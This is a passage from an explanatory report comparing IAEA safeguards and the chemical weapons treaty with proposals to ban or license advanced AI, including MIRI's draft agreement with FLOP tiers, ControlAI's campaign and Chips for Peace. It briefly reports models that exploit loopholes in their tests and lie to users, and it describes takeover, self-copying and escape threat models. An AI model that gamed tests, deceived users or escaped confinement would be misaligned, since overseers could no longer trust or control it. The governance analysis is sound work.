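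Two of these numbers seem to leave room for cheating. A state that diverted plutonium metal could turn it into finished bomb parts in ten days, while inspectors aimed only to detect the diversion within a month. The US Department of Energy has also declassified the fact that 4 kg of plutonium can be enough for a bomb, which is half the IAEA's figure, so that figure is better understood as a planning standard for inspections than as a physical minimum.

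A state may ask the IAEA to exempt small amounts of nuclear material from safeguards. The limits for the whole country are one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium combined, ten tonnes of natural uranium and twenty tonnes of thorium. Enriched uranium counts towards the kilogram according to its enrichment. Officials multiply its weight by the enrichment if it is at least 20 per cent uranium-235, and by five times the square of the enrichment if it is below 20 per cent. Either about 1.1 kg of uranium at 90 per cent or 80 kg at 5 per cent would therefore use up the allowance.

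Unlike the CWC's 100-gram exemption for each laboratory, the exemption from nuclear safeguards applies only if a government requests it. Its limit is a national total, so a thousand laboratories cannot together build up a large stock unnoticed.

Countries with almost no nuclear material can also sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the procedures. The original protocol required no initial report of a country's nuclear material and did not allow IAEA inspections. In 2005 the IAEA's governing board called this a weakness in the system. The revised version requires the report and allows inspections, and a country loses its eligibility when it decides to build a nuclear facility.

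The NPT leaves one larger gap in inspection because it bans nuclear explosives but not other military uses. A non-nuclear state may therefore withdraw uranium from safeguards to fuel a submarine. It must tell the IAEA how much it has withdrawn and promise not to use it in a weapon. The IAEA agrees to the procedures and timing but cannot approve or refuse the military activity.

### How inspectors balance the books at a fuel plant

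The main tool is material accountancy, which works much like a warehouse stock check. Seals and cameras back it up by showing whether anyone has moved material between checks.

When a government decides to build a plant that makes reactor fuel from low enriched uranium, it must give the IAEA the plant's design. The government and the IAEA then divide the plant into areas, with points where staff can measure all the uranium that enters or leaves. The government reports each month's changes in the uranium stock within 30 days of the end of the month. Periodically the operator stops production, cleans out the equipment and measures all the uranium on site. Inspectors come at about the same time to count and weigh a sample of drums and cylinders, and take pellets for laboratory analysis.

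Suppose the plant starts the year with 60 tonnes of uranium, receives 400 tonnes and sends out 399 tonnes as finished fuel and measured waste. The books should therefore show 61 tonnes. The physical count finds 60.7 tonnes. The calculation is:

60 + 400 − 399 − 60.7 = 0.3 tonnes

The missing 300 kg is "material unaccounted for", the difference between the book stock and the measured stock. It does not mean that anyone has stolen uranium. Scales are slightly wrong, samples vary, and uranium dust settles in filters and pipes, where some of it may stay until staff dismantle the plant. The figure can also be negative, as if the plant had gained uranium. At a power reactor, inspectors count whole fuel assemblies, so the figure should be zero.

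The inspectors then compare the 300 kg with the expected error. For uranium fuel plants, the IAEA expects a standard deviation of about 0.3 per cent, or 1.2 tonnes on 400 tonnes of material. The 300 kg is well within that, so this evidence alone gives the inspectors no reason for alarm.

An operator could hide a theft of uranium within this measurement error. If the uranium is 4 per cent uranium-235, the standard deviation of 1.2 tonnes contains 48 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA tries to keep false alarms at or below 5 per cent. If the errors follow a normal distribution, it can raise the alarm only when more than about 79 kg of uranium-235 appears to be missing. An operator who removed 75 kg, a full significant quantity, in small amounts over the year would trigger the alarm slightly less than half the time. To catch 90 per cent of such removals, the plant's measurements would have to be almost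 twice as accurate.

A cheat could also overstate the waste, put dummy pellets in the fuel, or borrow uranium from another plant on the day of the count. Inspectors therefore make their own measurements, use seals and cameras, and coordinate their checks across a country. Low enriched uranium would need further enrichment before it could go into a bomb, which gives inspectors more time to detect cheating.

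Accountancy is much weaker for plutonium. The expected error at a reprocessing plant is 1 per cent, so a plant handling 8 tonnes a year would have a standard deviation of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA can reduce the problem by balancing the books more often, with the operator keeping a nearly live record of the material in each piece of equipment. Realistic improvements in weighing would not remove it entirely, so inspectors at these plants rely heavily on cameras, seals and being there in person.

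The IAEA's template also allows more inspection where the risk is higher. Each plant's yearly limit on inspector-days depends on its "effective kilograms", a unit that counts plutonium at full weight and multiplies the weight of enriched uranium by the square of its enrichment. The limit is about 110 inspector-days for the fuel plant above, 50 for a power reactor, and about 2,700 for the plutonium plant. The plutonium plant would normally get 24 hours' notice of an inspection and the fuel plant a week, but inspectors may make some visits to either without notice.

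After its verification, the IAEA gives the government a statement of how much nuclear material is unaccounted for in each area and how accurate that figure is. Inspectors can report that a plant's material is accounted for without judging the government's intentions.

### What the Additional Protocol adds

Accounting for nuclear material at declared plants cannot reveal an undeclared plant. According to an IAEA booklet, the discovery of a secret weapons programme in Iraq, which already had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and later events in North Korea exposed this weakness. In May 1997 the agency's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which a state can sign in addition to its existing agreement.

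The protocol requires governments to report more, including information on uranium mines, exports of specified nuclear equipment and some nuclear waste that is no longer under safeguards. They must also report research and development related to enrichment, reprocessing, reactors and fuel, but not basic science. According to the Congressional Research Service (2017), the reports include approved plans for developing the nuclear fuel cycle over the next ten years. Analysts can use these reports to check whether a country's nuclear activities are consistent with each other. For example, a government that buys centrifuge parts but declares no enrichment plant will have to explain why.

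Inspectors also get access to more places. Under an ordinary agreement, routine inspectors may go only to agreed points in declared plants. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* describes a right to request access to any location the IAEA specifies, with at least 24 hours' notice for undeclared sites. Notice for certain visits within declared facilities can be as short as two hours, or less in exceptional circumstances. Inspectors may wipe surfaces and analyse the dust for particles of enriched uranium, which can reveal earlier work there.

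With the Additional Protocol in force, the IAEA can conclude that all nuclear material in a country remains in peaceful use, including any the country did not declare. It first reached this conclusion in 1999. Without the protocol, its conclusions normally cover only declared material. The NPT does not require states to sign the protocol. More than 140 states have signed it, but Brazil and Argentina have not.

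The nuclear-weapon states choose which measures in the model protocol to accept, while a non-nuclear state with a comprehensive agreement must accept all of them. When the American government sent its version to the Senate, the accompanying *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* papers included measures to manage inspectors' access and protect information of direct importance to national security.

### The tiers that others supplied

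Uranium counts as highly enriched once it contains 20 per cent uranium-235, a threshold that appears nowhere in the NPT. The IAEA treats uranium at or above this threshold as "direct use" material, meaning that it could go into a bomb without further enrichment, although weapon designers prefer far higher levels. At the threshold, the significant quantity falls from 75 kg of uranium-235 to 25 kg, and the detection goal from a year to a month.

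Uranium does not change suddenly at 20 per cent enrichment. At 19.9 per cent it is in the same category as reactor fuel at 4 per cent, though it is much closer to bomb material. Some IAEA rules account for this difference, since the number of effective kilograms rises smoothly with enrichment and the stricter inspection rules begin at 5 per cent. A country may lawfully enrich beyond 20 per cent under safeguards, so crossing that line is a reason for closer inspection but is not prohibited.

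Exporting countries added another set of tiers. Article III requires safeguards on exports of specially designed equipment but does not list the equipment. In 1971 a group of parties led by the Swiss official Claude Zangger began to draw up a list. An item on this "trigger list" may go to a non-nuclear state only if safeguards cover the nuclear material that the item will use or produce.

India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, led to the creation of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. One part of the group's guidelines covers reactors, reprocessing plants, enrichment plants and other specifically nuclear goods. The other covers goods with ordinary industrial uses that could make a major contribution to a bomb or a secret nuclear plant. In 1992 the group made comprehensive safeguards a general condition of supply, and in 2011 it adopted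 tighter conditions for enrichment and reprocessing technology.

The supplier groups' export rules are voluntary, and the IAEA is not a member of either group. Many developing countries regard the groups as a cartel that breaks the promise of exchange in Article IV. The suppliers can answer that Article III forbids certain exports and that Article IV does not require them to sell any particular item. Both positions have some basis in the treaty's text. In practice, a country can meet all its NPT obligations and still find that nobody will sell it an enrichment plant.

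Suppliers have also tried to discourage countries from building enrichment plants by guaranteeing fuel supplies. The IAEA owns a reserve of low enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, roughly enough to fill the core of one large power reactor, for countries whose normal supply fails for political reasons. Eligible countries need not give up enrichment. In a 2009 agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel in return for American nuclear cooperation. The agreement in effect adds a tier of prohibited activities that the NPT lacks, but only for the Emirates.

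### Watching a material instead of judging a purpose

The NPT allows France to have nuclear weapons but not Germany, whereas the CWC applies the same ban to all its members. The NPT also requires safeguards on a uranium plant in Germany but not on an identical plant in France.

The treaties also rely on different kinds of evidence. A chemical weapon can contain almost any poison, so the CWC's rules have to depend on why someone holds a chemical. All known nuclear weapons need plutonium, highly enriched uranium or, occasionally, uranium-233, which are hard to make. Inspectors can therefore cover every practical route to the bomb by tracking a few materials, and they can do most of their work without judging motives.

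Limits on the FLOP used to train AI resemble the nuclear approach because they also track an input that is hard to obtain. But uranium remains on site after a plant has processed it, so inspectors can weigh it a year later. Computation leaves no such material behind, so an AI inspector would have to count the chips or rely on records made while they ran.

A drawback of the nuclear approach is that the NPT has no counterpart to the CWC's test of whether quantities fit their purpose, or to its one-tonne ceiling. Japan lawfully owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, much of it stored in Europe, because it declares the plutonium and keeps it in peaceful use. A country that declared 40 tonnes of sarin for medical research would breach the CWC, even if its records were accurate.

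## The case for banning superintelligence and licensing what falls short of it

Other countries can tolerate Japan's 40 tonnes of plutonium partly because they would have some time to react if Japan began to build bombs, and partly because one more nuclear power would not by itself end civilisation. People who want to ban superintelligence think neither reason applies to AI. In their view, one superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, including its builders. They would therefore ban superintelligence in every country, leave most of today's AI in use, and license the systems in between.

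### Why they would close the top tier

The fullest version of the argument is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Scher and colleagues at MIRI's Technical Governance Team published in November 2025. It starts from the fact that nobody writes an AI's goals by hand, and developers cannot read the trained weights well enough to know what the system will do in a new situation. Current models already exploit loopholes in their tests and lie to users, although their developers try to stop them. The team expects that a far more capable system built the same way could pursue aims nobody chose and wipe out humanity, deliberately or as a side effect.

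They also think developers would get only one attempt. A safety method that worked on weaker systems would face its first real test on a system able to take over, and nobody could undo a failure.

If this is right, it hardly matters which country builds the system, and a partial ban only delays its development. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

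Scher and colleagues oppose licensing superintelligence for the same reason. A licence works when an applicant can show a regulator that a product is safe. They argue that nobody knows how to do this for a superintelligence, so a regulator would have no sound basis for approving one. They don't intend the ban to be permanent, though it might last decades. Governments could lift it once researchers had several years of success in solving alignment problems (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) and broadly agreed that their methods worked.

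Nobody knows how much further AI must advance before it becomes this dangerous. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given before the draft came out, compared the situation to driving towards a cliff in fog. It is sensible to brake early because the driver knows the edge is getting closer but cannot see it. MIRI therefore sets its limits well short of superintelligence, at a level that would forbid many systems that are probably harmless.

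The weakest part of the case is its estimate of the risk. Scher and colleagues say that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify a halt, and they cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of responding AI researchers put the chance of an outcome at least as bad as extinction at 10 per cent or more. The respondents were giving opinions, with no past cases from which to work out a probability. Still, governments often act on expert judgement when they can't measure a risk directly. Scher and colleagues add that a halt would reduce other dangers, such as mass unemployment and terrorist misuse, so people who doubt the extinction argument might support it anyway.

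### Why present AI could stay in use

Scher and colleagues considered a harsher plan in which governments would shut down chip production and destroy existing chips. This would greatly lengthen breakout time, the time a party would need to get from permitted activity to the banned thing after deciding to do so. They suggest a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the industry. They rejected the plan because they think inspectors can monitor chips well enough, and because people get a lot of value from existing AI.

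Their choice depends on their August 2025 judgement that running the existing models would not do much to bring superintelligence closer. If developers had already trained a model that was dangerous to run, inspectors would have to monitor how people used AI as well as how they trained it, which would be far more intrusive.

That judgement is now over a year old. In June 2026 Miotti wrote in Persuasion that Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from wide release because it could carry out cyberattacks. He also reported that the head of the US National Security Agency had confirmed that Mythos broke into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. Such hacking skill makes it harder to assume that all existing models are safe to leave in general use, though it is different from skill at building a superintelligence.

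### The four training tiers

MIRI's draft has an outright ban on superintelligence and three tiers for ordinary training, which depend on the number of FLOP in a run.

Anyone may train a model using less than 10^22 FLOP without reporting it or asking permission. Sixteen H100 chips would take about a week to reach this limit, so hobbyists are unlikely to cross it by accident.

Training runs from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP need approval in advance. Suppose a company wants to train a customer-service model with 10^23 FLOP. Its government must first send the agreement's technical body all the training code and data, along with an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors then visit the site. Both must approve the run in writing, and either can demand changes. During training, the technical body may ask for saved copies of the unfinished model, and it can order a pause if the model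 shows worrying abilities.

The company may use only techniques on an approved list, or whitelist. The list helps inspectors enforce a separate ban on some kinds of AI research, because an unfamiliar technique in the code is evidence that someone has been doing forbidden research.

Under the proposal, governments must prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Leading developers were already exceeding this limit in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

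A stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and openly published the weights of many. Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't stop people from using these models, but think governments can prevent large modifications to them.

As a result, companies that had powerful models before the agreement could keep using them, while newcomers could not lawfully train anything on the same scale. This resembles the NPT's special status for states that tested a bomb before 1967. The inequality would be milder than under the NPT, since anyone can download the published models.

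The technical body may also make exceptions for purposes such as medical technology, self-driving cars and safety tests. An exception can allow a run above 10^24 FLOP under supervision, or make approval the default in the middle tier. The United States and China could each veto an exception.

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the November draft on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, sets the same training limits but has a much looser middle tier. Developers would report their runs in advance and could go ahead if the inspecting agency did not respond within 30 days, though the agency could extend that deadline. The November draft requires explicit approval, but its commentary still describes the middle tier as "reporting but not approval", probably left over from a version like the companion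 text. The looser version is close to a CWC declaration, while the stricter one is a licence that a rival power can refuse.

### Chips and research

Training limits would be hard to enforce if anyone could own thousands of chips in secret. MIRI's draft therefore requires governments to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared, monitored facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares a cluster of this size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they were, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger facility and use it remotely, as cloud customers do.

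The limit on chips supports the limit on training. A cluster of 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10^24 FLOP, so training a prohibited new model on undeclared hardware would be very slow. The protection is weaker for existing models, because the same cluster could reach their limit of 10^23 FLOP in about ten weeks.

Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory, and sales to countries outside the agreement would normally be refused. Scher and colleagues hope that access to chips will encourage countries to join.

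The last part of the system restricts research, because better algorithms could keep improving AI even if training runs stopped growing. Scher and colleagues cite the transformer, the design behind most current language models. By one estimate, it cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of about seven, which equaled roughly two years of ordinary progress.

The draft restricts five kinds of research:

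- Training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train.
- Methods for training across scattered computers, or for evading the FLOP limits.
- New approaches to AI that do not use machine learning.
- Better ways to manufacture AI chips.
- Designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The technical body would ban some of this work and monitor the rest. Countries could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal.

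In his talk, Scher called verifying this ban one of the plan's weak points. A large training run needs a building full of chips, but a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new algorithm. MIRI's draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers and embedded auditors. It helps that only about 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies.

### How the tiers compare with the two treaties

The table pairs each part of the draft with the closest rule in the CWC and in the NPT system, which here includes IAEA safeguards and export controls. The last column shows which of these treaties Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for that part. The other pairings are inferences from the rules.

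| MIRI's draft | Nearest CWC rule | Nearest rule in the NPT system | Treaty cited as precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No superintelligence, for any country | No chemical weapons, for any party | No nuclear weapons, except for five states | NPT |
| No new training above 10^24 FLOP, or further training of existing models above 10^23 | No more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals per country | None | Neither |
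| Report, approval and whitelist from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | National approval, declaration and inspection for Schedule 1 production above 100 g | Declaration and safeguards for uranium enrichment | Neither |
| No report below 10^22 FLOP | No declaration for medical or research laboratories under 100 g | Exemption of small amounts at a state's request | Neither |
| Declared facilities for clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Declaration and inspection of weapons plants | Safeguards at nuclear plants | Both |
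| Exceptions for medicine, self-driving cars and safety tests | Permitted medical, research and protective work | Peaceful use under Article IV | Neither |
| Ban or monitoring for research that advances towards superintelligence | Ban on developing chemical weapons | Reports on fuel-cycle research under the Additional Protocol | NPT system, for interviews only |
| Normal refusal of chip sales to non-parties | Ban on Schedule 1 and 2 trade with non-parties | Safeguards as a condition of nuclear exports | Both |
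| Challenge inspections | Challenge inspections | Special inspections by the IAEA | Both |

The draft resembles the CWC most in its graded limits, but Scher and colleagues do not cite the CWC's schedules as the precedent for those limits. They cite a 1974 treaty that capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, a 1922 treaty that limited warships, and START I's limits on warheads. Their precedent for the research restrictions is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone created it. They use the CWC and NPT mainly as models for institutions and procedures.

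MIRI's tiers also resemble the CWC's less closely than the table suggests. Under the CWC, a government approves its own Schedule 1 laboratories, and the OPCW inspects them but has no veto. In MIRI's middle tier, a Chinese inspector could stop an American company's project, and vice versa. The CWC's one-tonne ceiling applies even to medical work, whereas MIRI's exceptions can exceed the training limit.

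Scher and colleagues model their opening article on Article I of the NPT, but its substance is closer to Article I of the CWC because it puts all parties under the same prohibition. Power within the agreement is less equal, since the United States and China would start as the only members of its Executive Council, each with a veto. The companion text to If Anyone Builds It instead proposes an agency modelled on the OPCW, with a conference of all the parties and a council of 15 members.

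MIRI's draft takes its challenge inspections from the CWC, where Article IX gives each party the right to request one and Part X of the Verification Annex contains the procedures. The draft makes them easier to block. Under the CWC, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote to stop it. Under the draft, the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could prevent an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues probably accepted this because neither country would be likely to join without it, and they expect each to use its own intelligence services to watch the other.

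### Where MIRI finds the older treaties too weak

Scher and colleagues credit the NPT with slowing the spread of nuclear weapons, but note that it failed to stop India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from getting them. The world has survived these failures, but they don't expect it to survive a similar failure with superintelligence, so they ask for more than the NPT does. Parties to their proposed agreement must not help anyone build a superintelligence, and must help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop countries outside the agreement from building one.

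The draft is also meant to prevent accidents. A government cannot build a nuclear bomb by mistake, but a developer might train a dangerous system without realising it. The draft therefore forbids activities that "materially advance toward" superintelligence, whatever the developer intends.

If a developer breaks the training limits without authorisation, MIRI's draft requires the parties to assume that it is trying to create superintelligence. For example, if a translation company secretly trained a model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP to improve its translations, the other parties could treat it as though it were trying to build superintelligence. This could have grave consequences, because the draft allows military action against such projects as a last resort.

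The CWC also puts some of the burden of proof on the holder, since a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose. But a laboratory that failed to declare some sarin could still show that it was for cancer research, and the government would then have breached only its duty to report. The IAEA comes closer to MIRI's rule when its inspectors look for diversion "for purposes unknown", although that phrase leaves the purpose open. MIRI's presumption makes violations much easier to establish, but it treats careless or merely greedy developers like reckless ones.

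Scher and colleagues also find smaller weaknesses. The IAEA system does not explicitly protect whistleblowers, so they would add protection from retaliation and a right to asylum. The CWC gives a government up to ten days to answer another party's questions about its compliance, and they would shorten this to five because AI advances quickly.

### The 2023 treaty for a global compute cap

MIRI's main training limit had appeared two years earlier in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), which proposed a moratorium above 10^24 FLOP and regulation above 10^21. Miotti wrote that the text incorporated principles from both the NPT and the CWC, but he did not say which provisions came from which treaty.

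Some provisions clearly borrow from the two treaties. Parties must work to share the benefits of safe AI globally, much as NPT parties agree in Article IV to cooperate on nuclear energy. Parties must also negotiate in good faith to end an AI arms race, a requirement that closely follows the wording of the NPT's Article VI. The ban resembles the CWC in its breadth, covering development, transfer, possession and use by both civilians and soldiers.

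That breadth is a problem because, read literally, the treaty would have required governments to take GPT-4 out of use. OpenAI had already released the model, which was well over the limit, when Miotti published his text. MIRI's draft avoids this by letting people keep running existing models.

Miotti's middle tier is looser than MIRI's. Each government would regulate its own developers, who would have to show that they were following safeguards such as risk assessments and outside audits. The treaty would come into force once two states had ratified it. It would start without an international inspectorate, which its parties would only promise to negotiate. That agency could lift the moratorium if it found compelling evidence that it could build advanced AI safely. Miotti expected the thresholds to fall as algorithms improved.

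### ControlAI's case in 2026

Miotti now makes the argument to a general audience through ControlAI. In Persuasion, he argues that international security rests on the assumption that humans control the most dangerous weapons. A nuclear missile does nothing until someone launches it, whereas a superintelligence could act on its own objectives. He concludes that pre-release safety tests and export controls, which the American government has begun to use, are not enough. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act without waiting for another warning shot.

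Miotti thinks a ban is enforceable because advanced AI needs a large industrial base that other countries can see. He cites the Federation of American Scientists, which used freely available satellite images to follow the construction of a large AI data centre in the United Arab Emirates. This is good evidence that outsiders can find very large sites, but much weaker evidence that they can tell what the chips inside are doing. Miotti also warns that better algorithms and smaller chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years.

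His historical argument is less convincing. He notes that people once doubted nuclear non-proliferation too, and that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But the NPT came into force only in 1970, so it can't explain the first 25 years of that record, and fear of retaliation probably explains much of the rest.

ControlAI wants countries to start with bans at home. It wrote its *UK ASI Draft Bill* with the help of a parliamentary lawyer, and Alex Sobel's bill is based on it. The draft would prohibit developing superintelligence in Britain, and monitor and restrict its "precursors", a term that is also central to the CWC. As MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) explains, bills like this rarely become law without government support, and MPs often use them to draw attention to an issue.

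A briefing by ControlAI proposes a national regulator with a three-tier licensing system for the AI that stays legal. The regulator would also prohibit AI systems from having certain abilities, including copying themselves without authorisation, breaking out of the environment that confines them, and improving themselves autonomously. These prohibitions target dangerous behaviour more directly than a FLOP limit does. However, a regulator can test for such abilities only once a model exists, which is why MIRI counts computation instead.

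### What the proposers concede

Scher and colleagues describe many of their numbers as guesses that need further study. In August 2025, for example, Scher put the chip limit at eight H100-equivalents. The November draft raised it to 16, but the notes to that draft say it may have to come back down to eight. The team members also say they are not policymakers and have little expertise in international law.

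Scher lists several ways in which AI differs from the technologies that earlier treaties controlled. Private companies build most AI, whereas governments own nuclear weapons. Most people already regarded nuclear and chemical weapons as dangerous, but they do not yet agree about AI. Far more money is also at stake. He compares the market for CFCs, the ozone-destroying chemicals that the Montreal Protocol phased out, which was worth about $10 billion, with Nvidia's stock-market value of about $4 trillion. Because the two figures measure different things, he puts the real gap at very roughly thirtyfold. He uses the older treaties only to show that governments have done similar things before, not to claim that an AI treaty would be easy.

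He thinks superintelligence would be easier to ban than nuclear weapons in one respect, because nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage over rivals, while a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owner too. This would give governments a strong reason to cooperate, but only if they believed it. A government that thought it could control a superintelligence would see it as a decisive weapon and have a strong reason to race to build it.

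Advocates' largest concession is that a ban lacks political support. Scher and colleagues write that the will to adopt their agreement does not exist, and that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to stop. Miotti calls an international ban "a tall order". MIRI replies that governments often reject a policy until a crisis or a change in public opinion makes it possible, and suggests smaller steps in the meantime. The United States and China could begin with a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then warn each other before large training runs, and only later negotiate limits.

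This gradual approach conflicts with the technical part of the case. Scher and colleagues claim that their agreement would be technically sufficient "if implemented today" but would become less effective as AI advanced. They repeated the claim in the conference version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which appeared in July 2026, eight months after the first version. With each year that governments spent building trust, more capable models would be in circulation and there would be more chips to find.

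## The case for offering access to AI in return for inspection

MIRI's draft uses access to chips to draw countries into a ban. Other writers think governments accept limits when they get something worthwhile in return, so an AI agreement should share the technology with countries that accept inspections. They base this on the NPT's peaceful-use bargain and Atoms for Peace, an older American offer.

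### Atoms for Peace

On 8 December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that governments with nuclear material pool some of it in a new international agency for use in medicine, farming and power generation. The speech led to the creation of the IAEA, which began work in 1957. The shared stockpile stayed small, and most countries got their reactors and fuel directly from the United States or another supplier, on condition that they used them peacefully.

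The IAEA's founding statute made inspection a condition of the agency's help. A country that obtained a reactor through the agency had to let inspectors check it, while a country that requested no help did not have to accept inspections. If a country broke the terms, the agency could stop the aid and call for the return of material and equipment.

For about fifteen years before the NPT opened for signature in 1968, governments traded peaceful nuclear technology for promises and inspection without a worldwide ban on new nuclear-weapon states. In that respect, Atoms for Peace is a closer precedent than the NPT for an AI agreement that forbids nothing outright.

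### Chips for Peace

The fullest AI version comes from Cullen O'Keefe, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI who previously worked at OpenAI. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, starts from the fact that the United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the AI chip supply chain. Together they can decide who gets the hardware. He would have them use that power to support an agreement open to most states willing to accept its terms, which are three commitments:

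- **Safety regulation.** Each member makes developers on its territory meet common standards against catastrophic risks, and monitors the companies that use the most cloud computing. Models without dangerous capabilities stay outside the agreement.
- **Benefit-sharing.** The countries that gain most from AI contribute to programmes for the others, especially poorer members.
- **Nonproliferation.** Members coordinate export controls and security so that outsiders cannot build, buy or steal high-risk systems, except on terms the members set.

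O'Keefe leaves open what the benefits would be because countries' needs differ, and he wants the recipients to lead in defining them. His examples include subsidised use of existing models, help in adapting them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for inference, training for local institutions, and cash.

If Kenya joined, it would have to pass a law requiring safety tests for frontier models, find out which companies were using the most computing power in its data centres, and stop restricted chips from passing through to non-members. In return, it might choose reserved computing capacity to run a medical model in Swahili. If it let a developer skip the tests, it would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier chips and software.

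An international organisation would write the standards, but Kenya's own regulator would enforce them. O'Keefe thinks states are not ready to let a world body regulate their AI industries directly. He proposes that the organisation's experts carry out inspections, that members review one another, and that powerful states use their intelligence services and diplomacy to find and correct lapses. His models are the IAEA and the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering and has its members assess each other.

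O'Keefe's proposal bans no category of AI for members in advance. If tests found that a model posed a serious danger, the rules would determine "whether and how" its developer could deploy it. So one model might never reach the public, while another of similar ability is sold with safeguards. Non-members would face something closer to a ban, because members would work together to keep them from getting high-risk systems.

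The NPT treats its own members unequally. O'Keefe's plan mainly separates members from outsiders, although in practice members with large AI companies would still have far more control than members who rent access. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, Hatz (2025) notes that plans built on a "club" of advanced states risk deepening global inequality. Critics make the same complaint about the nuclear system.

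### An inspector for the most powerful systems

A year before O'Keefe, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) made a better-known proposal for "something like an IAEA". Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote it with his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. An international authority would oversee any project above a threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether they met safety standards, and limit how widely developers deployed them. Tracking computing power and energy use would help it find the projects. Before the authority existed, companies could voluntarily adopt some of the rules, and national governments could follow.

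Developers above the threshold could continue if they passed the checks, while companies and open-source projects below it would need no such licences or audits. The three founders argued that it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult to stop the creation of superintelligence", because the cost of building it falls every year and the number of builders is growing. They thought stopping it would require something like global surveillance, and even that might fail.

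That argument also creates a difficulty for the founders' own plan, because an authority that can find every project above a threshold to inspect it can also find them all to enforce a ban. They could reply that inspection needs less surveillance, since developers who expect approval have a reason to come forward, while those facing a ban have a reason to hide. This is a fair point about ordinary companies, but it applies much less to a government that wants to keep a military project secret.

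OpenAI's text proposes inspections like those in the nuclear system, but without the bargain that goes with them. It predicts great economic benefits from AI but doesn't promise any country a share in return for accepting audits. A country without an AI industry would give up little by agreeing, since it has nothing above the threshold to inspect, but it would also have no particular reason to help catch violators elsewhere.

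Altman returned to the idea in October 2026, when he told employees about three proposals the industry had discussed for developing AI safely, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. One was an IAEA-like body, and Correio do Estado's *Sam Altman alerta para um possível final "terrível"*, a Brazilian summary of the report, says he appeared to favour it. Inc. Russia adds that such a body would depend on cooperation from the countries that build frontier models, including China. These accounts rely on unnamed people familiar with an internal meeting, so they are weaker evidence of OpenAI's position than the 2023 text.

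Altman called another option the "Demis plan", after Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. The leading laboratories would merge or work through a single international organisation, which would supply models to the participating countries. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund together, inspired the plan. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* attributes the original idea to Hassabis.

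In a 2023 interview with the Guardian, Hassabis suggested a more gradual approach. It would start with scientific reports like those of the UN's climate panel, then add an international centre for AI safety research, and perhaps one day a body like the IAEA to audit AI systems. Countries would gain knowledge about safety early on, and inspection would come last. The consortium that Altman described offers them much more, namely the models themselves.

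The consortium also has a failed nuclear precedent in the Baruch Plan of 1946. As Hatz describes it, nations would have handed nuclear technology to an international organisation with a monopoly on dangerous activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and one analysis in Hatz's review attributes this to a belief that it would cement American dominance. The accounts of Altman's talk leave open whether governments would let only the consortium build the most powerful AI, closing that tier to everyone else, or let rival laboratories continue outside it, making the consortium one more competitor.

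By late November, OpenAI's leaders had moved closer to supporting a ceiling on AI's intelligence. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Altman and Brockman wanted AI laboratories to agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence becomes, with safeguards required before each increase. At any given time, such an agreement would forbid AI above a certain level of intelligence, and that level would rise as safeguards improved. MIRI's ban, by contrast, would lift only once researchers had solved alignment.

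### What American and Chinese experts have proposed

An inspector would matter most in the United States and China. In September 2026, news outlets reported that American and Chinese experts had jointly proposed an IAEA-style inspector for large data centres.

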